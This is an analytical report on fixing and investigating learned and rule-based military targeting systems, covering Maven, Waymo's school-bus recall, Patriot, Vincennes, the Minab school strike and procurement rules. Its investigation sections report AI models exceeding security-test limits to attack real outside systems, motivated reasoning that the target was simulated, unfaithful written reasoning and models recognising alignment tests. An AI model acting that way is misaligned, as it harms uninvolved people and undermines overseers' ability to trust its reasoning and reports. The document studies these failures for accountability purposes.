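Model editing works less well than earlier tests suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested editing methods on ordinary question answering and found a success rate of 38.5 percent, compared with about 96.8 percent in earlier evaluations. The main reason for the gap was that the earlier evaluations fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded, so each new word followed from a correct beginning. In use, the model has only its own previous words to continue from.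 The methods also failed badly after 1,000 successive edits, which is a small number for a system that must be updated throughout a war.

These were edits to facts in language models, so they do not show what would happen to an image recogniser. But they suggest that a targeting system should keep facts that change, such as whether a building is now a school, in a database that people can correct rather than in the model's weights.

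**Filters** block a fault's consequences without correcting the fault. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used them twice in 2026 while it worked on lasting remedies. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its cars' operation and updated their maps because they could drive into standing water on faster roads, and it restricted freeway driving because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. People can read such limits and apply them quickly, but each limit also prevents some good performance. In air defence, a filter that removed the hostile label from every track in a return corridor would protect friendly jets, but it would also protect any missile that flew through the corridor.

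### Maven and the burnt-out tank

Project Maven's image recognition is an example of retraining at its most useful. The developers repaired the failure in Ukraine that ARI described by adding to the software's training data, because there was no wrong line of code to correct.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had taken over much of Maven, had not usually trained its models to recognise destroyed equipment. Mark Munsell, the agency's director of data and innovation, said in May 2023 that it was now doing so because the war in Ukraine had made this relevant (Albon, 2023). If software counts a burnt-out tank as a working one, a commander may overestimate the enemy's strength or waste a missile on a wreck.

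Rules for recognising a destroyed tank would be very hard to write. The tank may have lost its turret, or it may look intact from above except for scorch marks, which can resemble shadow or mud. An analyst can recognise most of these cases without being able to list the conditions. But she can label several thousand pictures, and training on them can produce a decision rule that also works on wrecks nobody labelled. The best reply to premise 2 is therefore that retraining can repair a whole class of errors that no one could have fixed by writing rules.

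It is much less clear how well this worked. Albon gives no accuracy figures from before and after, and The Kyiv Independent, summarising a New York Times report of April 2024, described Maven's results in Ukraine as mixed. The new category could also have caused new errors if the model began to label dirty or camouflaged tanks as destroyed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that users can check the labels that the vision models propose, so people can catch some of these errors. But with thousands of detections to check, they may look more carefully at the proposed targets than at the vehicles labelled as destroyed.

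### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo's 2025 recall is a better-documented repair. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. That autumn, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. Waymo trains neural networks for much of its driving software but has not said how much of the faulty part was learned.

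The fault was a regression. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars had long had a feature to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Nobody had meant to change the priority feature, but with the new predictions a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and move on to clear the way.

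Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September and found the cause in October, after noticing that its cars were passing buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying still for a bus took priority over getting out of its way. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Its engineers had found a specific cause in a complicated, partly learned system within about a month, though advocates of written rules might reply that this cause, a wrong order of priorities, closely resembles a rule.

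The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by late November, when Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had a suitable fix. Five of the 19 came after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring the district about its updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some cars may not have had the new software yet. By mid-January the count was 24, according to School Transportation News.

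One of the later cases had a different cause, and correcting the car's priorities could not have prevented it. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

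The cars may also have had trouble recognising the buses' signals. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to improve this. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, complained to the paper that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". His complaint was fair, because a ticket does not change a car's software until engineers act on it.

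In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most incidents could have come after the repair even if the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds, because the fault had been on the road for only about two months before it and nearly a year had passed since. Outsiders cannot calculate the rate because NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, as the news blog Bot Mutiny noted in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Austin's district police had issued 25 tickets by early March, only one more than the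 mid-January count of violations, and that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since that month. The repair probably helped a good deal but was incomplete.

### One update for every copy

Defenders of learned systems also point out that one update reaches every copy. Waymo, for example, updated its whole affected fleet in 12 days. An army that finds a bad habit in its air-defence crews has to retrain them one by one and repeat the training as new people arrive.

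This is an advantage over people, but rule-based software has it too. The corrected Patriot code would have fixed every battery that installed it. Delivering a repair depends more on communications than on the kind of software, and a unit in the field may have a worse connection than a robotaxi. Updates can also spread faults. All 3,067 recalled cars had the school-bus fault because all had received the August release. Developers can limit this by updating a few units first and watching them, as Waymo did with its repair. But an air-defence system meets real missiles only in wartime, so a few weeks of peacetime use on a few batteries would reveal very little.

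The burnt-out tank is still the better argument for retraining. Changing a rule is safer when engineers can identify the fault and find every place that depends on it, because they can then predict which cases the change will affect. The fault in Patriot's clock was of this kind, although the first attempt to improve the clock went wrong. Patriot's misclassification of aircraft as missiles fit this description less well, and repeated changes to the code did not fully fix it. Some faults in rule-based weapons may persist because nobody can write a rule that would remove them.

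## Investigating after an incident: what each kind of system leaves as evidence

A military inquiry into a mistaken attack has to establish what happened and in what order, why it happened, who is responsible and what must change. The software can supply only part of the evidence.

| Question | Evidence needed | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Time-stamped sensor data, launch records, radio recordings | The inquiry relies on memories of a few confused seconds |
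| Cause | Exact software version and settings, inputs and internal state, what each screen showed, independent data such as the aircraft's own flight recorder | Engineers test the wrong version, or repeat the system's own error |
| Responsibility | Orders, rules of engagement, approvals, training records, operators' actions | Whoever fired takes all the blame |
| Remedy | Tests of the old and the changed system, reports of similar near misses | The repair covers one case or causes a regression |

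Finding the cause of an accident can conflict with finding who is responsible, because witnesses who fear punishment have a reason to keep quiet. The US Air Force therefore often holds two investigations after a serious accident. A safety board can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them, and a separate board writes a public report.

### Readable code, missing records: Patriot in 1991

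After the Gulf War, engineers could read every rule in Patriot's software, yet the US Army could not reliably establish how many Scuds the system had stopped. Patriot units fired at about 44 Scuds. The Army reported a success rate of 96 percent in March 1991, 69 percent in May and 59 percent in April 1992. Israel's wartime defence minister and chief of staff later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the dispute for a panel set up by the American Physical Society.

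The uncertainty arose mainly because American commanders had decided against data recorders. Many other air-defence radars had built-in recorders. A Patriot operator could print some tracking data by pressing a button, but crews did not do this routinely, and the printouts were far from a continuous record. A few units pointed video cameras at their screens.

The Army also examined craters and debris. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer investigated about a third of the engagements, days or weeks after the impacts, when people had often filled in the craters and taken the debris away. Two MIT scientists used television news footage instead, and their scores contradicted the Army's. Sullivan and colleagues found most of the technical objections to the video analysis weak and thought the Army should have used the footage too.

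Patriot was therefore traceable but not auditable. GAO could explain the clock fault behind the failed intercept at Dhahran partly because Israeli recorders had captured the drift two weeks earlier. Without such data, an engineer could work out from the code what Patriot would do with a given track, but not which tracks it had received.

Investigators can miss an incident even when it is in the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during security tests. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three. Staff found the fourth, from January, only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with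 signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as severe. Investigators could also miss a mistake in the records of a targeting platform with 100,000 users, especially if nobody complains about it.

### What the tapes from USS Vincennes showed

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and gaining speed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated this to the press the same day.

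Aegis had recorded the engagement on tape. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the tapes that the airliner had climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at about 13,500 feet. Its transponder had sent a civilian code. One operator had reported a military code, and investigators thought he had probably left his IFF equipment set to the airport's position, where it picked up a military aircraft.

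The tapes allowed the inquiry to rule out an error in Aegis's altitude measurements. It attributed the false reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people fit what they see to the attack they expect. The tapes could not confirm this, because they recorded data and console actions but not the operators' thoughts. They did point to a practical remedy. The large displays the captain watched did not show altitude, so he depended on someone reading it from a smaller screen. The inquiry recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large displays.

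The Vincennes case supports the use of recorders more than the use of written rules, because the same tapes would have contradicted the crew if the ship had used a learned classifier. The case also shows why an inquiry should not treat sincere testimony as a measurement, even when several witnesses agree.

### Replaying rule-based software

A replay starts from the software version, settings and internal state at the beginning of the incident. Engineers feed in the recorded inputs with their original timing and compare the output with the log. If the two differ, the version is wrong or the record is incomplete, and the engineers must fix the problem before going further. Once they match, the engineers can change one thing at a time and see whether the mistake disappears.

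In the invented example of the friendly jet, the unchanged replay marks the track as hostile. Either adding a valid IFF reply or reducing the dive to 9 degrees removes the label, but raising the altitude does not. The engineer can then look up the complete condition in the code, and investigators can ask who approved it.

Recorded inputs remain valid only until the replay departs from the original events. If the altered software doesn't launch a missile, the recording cannot show what the jet would have done over the next minute, because the recorded jet had a missile flying towards it. Engineers need a simulation from that point on, and its assumptions become part of the evidence.

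### Replaying a frozen learned model

Engineers can put a learned model with frozen weights through the same procedure, and it will repeat its mistake if they run it deterministically. By changing the inputs, they can measure the output's sensitivity, which is how much it depends on each part of the input.

Suppose an image-recognition network gives a lorry carrying drainpipes a score of 0.94 for "missile launcher", where anything above 0.80 counts as a detection. Engineers cover parts of the image in turn with a grey patch. The score is 0.92 with the lorry's shadow covered, 0.90 with the road covered and 0.31 with the pipes covered. The detection therefore depended on the pipes, although the engineers have found no instruction about pipes.

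This method can miss a cause. If the pipes and the lorry's long chassis are each enough to produce a high score, covering either one leaves the score almost unchanged, and only covering both shows that the score depends on them. The grey patch can also distort the result, because the network may respond oddly to pictures unlike those in its training data.

A better test is to run the network on new photographs. If it labels 140 of 200 lorries with pipes as launchers but only 3 of 200 similar lorries without them, the inquiry has found a type of error that extends well beyond the incident. This is enough to justify withdrawing the model, warning its users or ordering retraining, but it does not show which training choice caused the error. The inquiry must then consider the responsibility of whoever tested the network and approved its use.

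### Replaying a reasoning system

Engineers can make a reasoning system repeat a single run exactly, but the same situation could have produced many other runs. If they change a sentence in the input, everything the model writes afterwards may change, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the sentence's meaning. They therefore have to run both versions of the input many times and compare how often the mistake occurs.

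The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this for its own incident. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on, when the model went beyond the exercise and tried to attack real, uninvolved people. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 test runs, so an investigator who looked at one run chosen at random would probably have seen nothing wrong.

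Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, resumed the worst run from just before a key step in the attack. On long tasks, the software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator answered the model's commands so that nothing reached the internet.

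Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 such edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. A lack of information about the target therefore cannot have been the whole cause, and a plain prohibition greatly reduced the attacks but did not reliably prevent them.

These rates are uncertain because the samples are small. Three runs in 25 is 12 percent, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. Seeing no mistakes in 25 runs would also be weak evidence of safety, because a model that makes a certain mistake in 5 percent of runs has more than a one-in-four chance of not making it in any of the 25.

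A reasoning model may also respond to signs that a replay is a simulation, a problem that does not arise when rule-based software is rerun on a recorded radar track. Järviniemi and colleagues left one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, out of these results because its reasoning referred to simulation too often for them to trust the comparison. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. A military inquiry that compared a repaired targeting model with the old one could face the same problem.

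### Which input mattered most?

Some explanation methods score each input by its contribution to the output. The score depends on what the method compares the input with, and for the jet, a different comparison gives a different answer.

Compared with a baseline of zero, speed contributed the most to the four-weight classifier's total, at 2.52, while the missing IFF reply contributed 1.10. But zero is a strange baseline for an aircraft's speed. If the jet is instead compared with a typical friendly aircraft, flying level at 250 metres per second and 5,000 metres with a working transponder, speed contributes only 0.27, the dive 0.84 and the missing reply 1.10. Both calculations are correct, but investigators using the first would look at the pilot's speed, while those using the second would look at the people who maintained the transponder.

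A plausible-looking explanation of a deep network's decision may have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. Some methods passed the test, but others still produced almost the same highlights, so those highlights could not have explained the trained network's decision. An inquiry should ask for this kind of check before it accepts such highlights as evidence.

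### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to identify what a model's internal activity represents and how it leads to an output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces such paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model, used it to form a hypothesis, and suppressed or strengthened the corresponding activity in the original to see whether the output changed as predicted.

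One example was the sum 36 + 59. The model used two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, instead of the method it had used.

The intervention is the most useful part for an inquiry because it tests a cause, while a highlighted picture only suggests one. But the researchers reported that their tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful trace leads to a pattern of activity that researchers have interpreted and labelled, so two experts may disagree about what it means, whereas they could not disagree about what "diving at more than 10 degrees" means. An investigator also needs access to the weights, which a commercial supplier may not want to provide.

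### How far to trust written reasoning

Unlike Patriot or an image recogniser, a reasoning system leaves a text that seems to explain its decision. That text would be excellent evidence if it reliably showed what caused the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what caused its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Someone who looked for the cause only in the written reasoning would usually have missed it.

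These figures may be too pessimistic for harder decisions. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. If the model can't reach an answer without intermediate steps, the text has to contain much of the real computation and is harder to falsify. Combining 20 intelligence reports may be a task of this kind. But a wrong database label, such as "military facility", works much more like a hint, because one short line can settle the answer without any working.

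In the 2026 AISI investigation, models' reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they continued the attack, depending on the model. This does not measure faithfulness directly, since harm may have played no part in the other runs. But an investigator reading the reasoning would often find nothing about harm, the most important consideration. In the invented scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, 45 percent of its answers identified such a test. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

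Interviewing a model after an incident is a poor substitute for replaying the incident. With about four edits to the summary, most of Mythos 5's answers to direct questions described the attack as harmful and outside the exercise, but its behaviour in the resumed runs did not change. Many of its answers about whether the target was real also contained bad arguments. For example, it claimed that a file of instructions for AI coding tools in the target's project showed that the project's owner was an AI agent, although many human programmers have such files. Every argument that the researchers classed as clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue.

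Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it can mislead a monitor who reads the text and finds an innocent-looking explanation. But they also write that they could not have understood the incident without the model's reasoning. It suggested that the model attacked because it had taken the target for a simulation, and they used replays to test that hypothesis. An inquiry can likewise use written reasoning as a lead to check.

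### Are people any easier to investigate?

Defenders of learned systems can reply that military inquiries have always dealt with people, whose reasoning nobody can trace either. Three US F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait in March 2026, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blames "Kuwaiti air defenses", says that the cause is under investigation and does not mention a pilot firing on the aircraft. Press reports said that the pilot of an allied fighter fired the shots.

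If those reports are right, investigators can study the radar data and radio calls and ask the pilot what he thought he saw. But they cannot put him back in the cockpit 100 times, with an extra radio warning half the time, to find out whether the warning would have stopped him. His memory may also have changed since the incident. In a later case, on 4 December, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The investigation into that incident has only just begun.

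The objection is sound about causes. A frozen model stays the same after an incident, and engineers can test it thousands of times, so in some ways it is easier to investigate than a pilot, whose memory can fade. An armed force that accepts a pilot's imperfect account cannot consistently reject every learned model just because nobody can trace its decisions to a rule.

But a court martial can question a pilot about his decision, weigh his explanation and punish him, none of which it can do to a model. After a model's error, the inquiry has to find the people who approved the model, chose its limits or accepted its recommendation, and each may have had good reason to rely on somebody else. Unlike one pilot's mistake, which does not normally cast doubt on every other pilot, an unexplained error in a model casts doubt on every copy, and the commander must decide whether to withdraw them all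 in the middle of a war.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is the most serious known case in which an AI-supported system may have contributed to a mistaken attack. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles in a US airstrike hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Another UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died. Both death tolls appear in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

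Strong evidence indicates that the United States carried out the strike on the Iranian school, although by late September it had not officially accepted responsibility. WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that a formal investigation had followed a preliminary assessment. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting said the first findings appeared to indicate an American strike, probably after an intelligence error, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Admiral Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

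The source of the error also seems fairly clear. The school stood on a block that included buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. US military databases still listed the school's site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

Maven's part is much less certain. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg, according to EconoTimes, that Maven recommended the school's site as a target for the first day, that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Pentagon officials reply that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. Both accounts can be true, because a person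 can approve a recommendation without checking it.

These accounts do not establish whether a language model handled this target, what the person who approved it saw on the screen, or whether analysts without Maven would have made the same mistake, since an outdated record could mislead them too.

A replay could answer part of this. Investigators could run the February version of Maven on the original data, then with the record corrected to show a school, and then with the old record and the missed note. If the recommendation disappeared only in the second run, the database record was a cause and Maven had failed to use the note. If it also disappeared in the third run, investigators would mainly need to find out why the note had not reached Maven.

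Such a replay is possible only if someone kept the February version. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes, The Yeshiva World reports. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in civilian use, but it still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. These changes look sensible given what is known about the error, but outsiders cannot judge whether the changes address the main cause because the Pentagon has not published its findings.

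Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Members of Congress demanded in July that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Representative Jason Crow asked again in October for a release date. Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections in November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had announced no date.

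## Explainability requirements in weapons procurement

An inquiry can replay a targeting system only if someone has kept the right version and the inputs, and investigators can access them. Armed forces largely settle this in the purchase contract, years before an incident. Premise 4 of the argument for fixed rules was that armed forces need software they can trace and repair, partly because the law requires it. If the rules for buying weapons do require it, suppliers should have trouble selling learned models.

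### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It is not a statute. The armed services must follow it, but it applies to suppliers only through their contracts. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. In both, the technology and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

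This clause was new in 2023. The original policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required an interface that trained operators could readily understand, with "traceable feedback on system status", but did not require anyone to be able to explain the technology. It was stricter about retesting, however, and required a regression test of the software after any change that followed the first operational tests. The 2023 version still requires testing after changes, but it no longer specifies regression tests and leaves more of the details to the Pentagon's test office.

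The explainability clause requires designers to provide only an "appropriate" degree of explainability, consistent with the possible consequences of a mistaken engagement or of outside interference. Asking more of a missile battery than of a radio jammer is sensible, but the directive sets no minimum for either. It also does not define "explainable", "auditable" or "relevant personnel". It separately gives officials the job of turning the Pentagon's AI principles into "concrete, testable requirements". One of those principles is called "traceable", but it concerns documentation and whether staff understand the technology, so a system can meet it even if nobody can trace an output to a written instruction.

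### Whether a learned model can comply

The clause applies to "technologies and data sources" and does not mention individual decisions. In the invented case of the network that mistook a lorry carrying drainpipes for a missile launcher, the developers could explain how image recognition works, where the training pictures came from and how the network performed in tests. That would arguably satisfy the clause, although it would not explain the mistake.

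On a stricter reading of the clause, someone must be able to explain why the network labelled this particular lorry as a launcher. Engineers could partly explain this by covering the pipes and testing the network on new photographs. They would fail completely only if the clause required them to trace the label to a rule that a person wrote, and nothing in its wording supports that.

The directive requires the technology to be explainable "by" relevant personnel, so they must be able to give the explanation themselves. The clause seems to be mainly about engineers, testers and the officials who approve the weapon, because the directive deals with operators separately, requiring a clear interface and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

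The directive does not require "relevant personnel" to work for the government, although it restricts its working group on autonomous weapons to federal employees and serving military personnel. If a supplier's engineers count as relevant personnel, a company could comply while keeping its weights secret, and military investigators would have to rely on the company's explanation of its own product. A buyer who wants to avoid this has to specify in the contract who gets access.

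Software built on written rules can also fail an explainability requirement. Patriot's launch logic was simple, but the tactical director who ordered launchers to "ready" in April 2003 could not have explained it at the time.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

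The reviewers' checklists cover human judgement, safety, testing, training and legal review, but do not mention explainability. If the weapon contains AI, the reviewers check that it is consistent with the AI principles, which include auditable methods and documentation.

Before the weapon is fielded, the reviewers also need proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement resembles premise 2, but it concerns the speed of a repair rather than whether the repair leaves everything else unchanged. Testers must also confirm that the algorithms of AI systems "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which describes retraining a model much better than it describes editing a rule.

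Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, if the systems target equipment rather than people. Patriot and Aegis seem to fit this description, so the exemption can cover the kind of weapon with the best-documented record of friendly fire. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and a weapon's category depends partly on how its owner intends to use it. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons capable of acting autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

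The directive covers only weapons, so it probably does not apply to the Maven Smart System, which reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target but cannot fire anything. The House Armed Services Committee wants to close part of this gap by extending the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change".

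The explainability clause still applies to exempt weapons and to weapons that go ahead under the waiver for urgent military need, which covers only the review. But nobody outside the ordinary procurement process has to check that these weapons comply.

Little is known about how the review works in practice. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full review. DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked how the Pentagon was carrying out the revised directive and learned little. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to concerns that included accountability.

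### The missing 2026 revision

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to what the directive requires.

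The memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and does not mention explainability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. A commander could do both with a network that nobody understands, by watching its error rate and switching it off when the rate rises. The memorandum does not order the Pentagon to delete the explainability clause, but the update would not have to include one if it closely followed the memorandum's wording.

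### How Military Standard 882E grades software

Unlike the 2012 version, the 2023 directive also cites Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. The standard is much more specific than the explainability clause. It grades software by how much control it has over a hazard and how bad an accident could be. The table lists the work the standard requires when a failure could kill someone.

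| Software's control over the hazard | Analysis required | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, with no safe opportunity to intervene | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In depth |
| Acts alone, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In depth |
| Needs a person or another control to complete the command, and has independent backups | Requirements, architecture and design | In depth |
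| Supplies information that influences an operator's decision | Requirements and architecture | In depth |
| Has no effect on safety | None | None |

If engineers count a mistaken launch at a friendly aircraft as an accident, a Patriot battery in automatic mode belongs in one of the first two rows, and someone has to analyse its code. Software that only suggests targets to an analyst belongs lower down, assuming the analyst really makes the decision. If Hawley is right that poor training can make a system fully automated in practice, some decision-support software should be graded higher than its intended role implies.

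Analysing the code works well for written rules. For example, a reviewer could question the 10-degree dive limit in the hypothetical air-defence rule before any aircraft flew.

The same analysis reveals much less about a neural network. The code that runs the network may be a short, flawless program that multiplies and adds numbers. Two networks could run on the same code, and one could recognise ambulances reliably while the other mistakes them for missile launchers, because their weights differ. A reviewer cannot judge those weights one by one. She can still check the program that loads the picture or passes on the label, where faults also matter.

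The standard does not ban such software, however. If a project leaves the top-grade work incomplete, its managers must record the software's contribution to risk as high. They must then pay for the missing work or ask a senior acquisition official to accept the risk. A learned model can therefore pass without that work if the official accepts the risk. The standard also binds a supplier only when the contract cites it.

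### Testing what nobody can read

Testers have to judge a learned model mostly by its behaviour. They start by specifying where it should work, such as in daylight over desert. They collect pictures that the developers have not used and count errors separately for lorries, ambulances and wrecks, because a good average can hide a very poor result in one category. They also add smoke, blur and decoys, because an enemy will do the same. Once the weapon is in service, the directive requires monitoring for changes in its surroundings, input data and use that could cause failures.

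This approach requires a large number of tests. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent and realistic tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Patriot made roughly one mistaken engagement for every 20,000 coalition sorties in 2003, so testers would need about 60,000 realistic friendly flights without a mistake to show that a new system would do better. A simulator can produce that many, but the result is worth little if the simulator leaves out the kind of radar interference that created the false track in April 2003.

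Rule-based software has the same statistical problem, which is why the standard requires testing as well as analysis. The advantage of rule-based software is that reviewers can also get evidence by reading the rules. A reviewer who knew which missiles Iraq had could have seen that Patriot's criteria were too broad without running any flight tests.

Retraining a model weakens the evidence from its earlier tests, because those results came from a model with different weights. Testers can reuse their test images, but they have to run them again. They also need some new images each time, because a developer who has tuned the model to the old ones may get an inflated score.

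### Allied principles and the law on new weapons

American allies have their own versions of these requirements. In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including "explainability and traceability". The British Ministry of Defence issued its rules on dependable AI in 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions covers all new weapons.

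| Text | Force | What it requires on explanation |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles | Political commitment, with no legal penalty | AI that is appropriately understandable and transparent |
| JSP 936 | Binds the ministry's staff, and suppliers through contracts | Appropriate understanding of systems and their outputs |
| Article 36 | Binds the states that have joined the protocol, including Britain but not the United States | Nothing directly; states must determine whether using the weapon would be illegal |

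The British wording is more demanding than the American in one way. It builds on a 2022 principle that the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of AI systems "and their outputs", whereas the American clause covers technologies and data sources. A British official could therefore more easily argue that somebody must explain why a network classified a lorry as a launcher. But "appropriate" is as open to interpretation in the British wording as in the American.

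Article 36, the only one of the three that is international law, requires reviewers to decide whether a weapon is legal, including whether soldiers can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. Reviewers therefore need to predict the weapon's behaviour, whereas traceability helps explain that behaviour afterwards. A simple weapon with a narrow list of targets is easier to review, whether or not its rules came from training. For a complicated learned model, the lawyers depend on test results and on how closely the tests resemble the war in which soldiers will use it.

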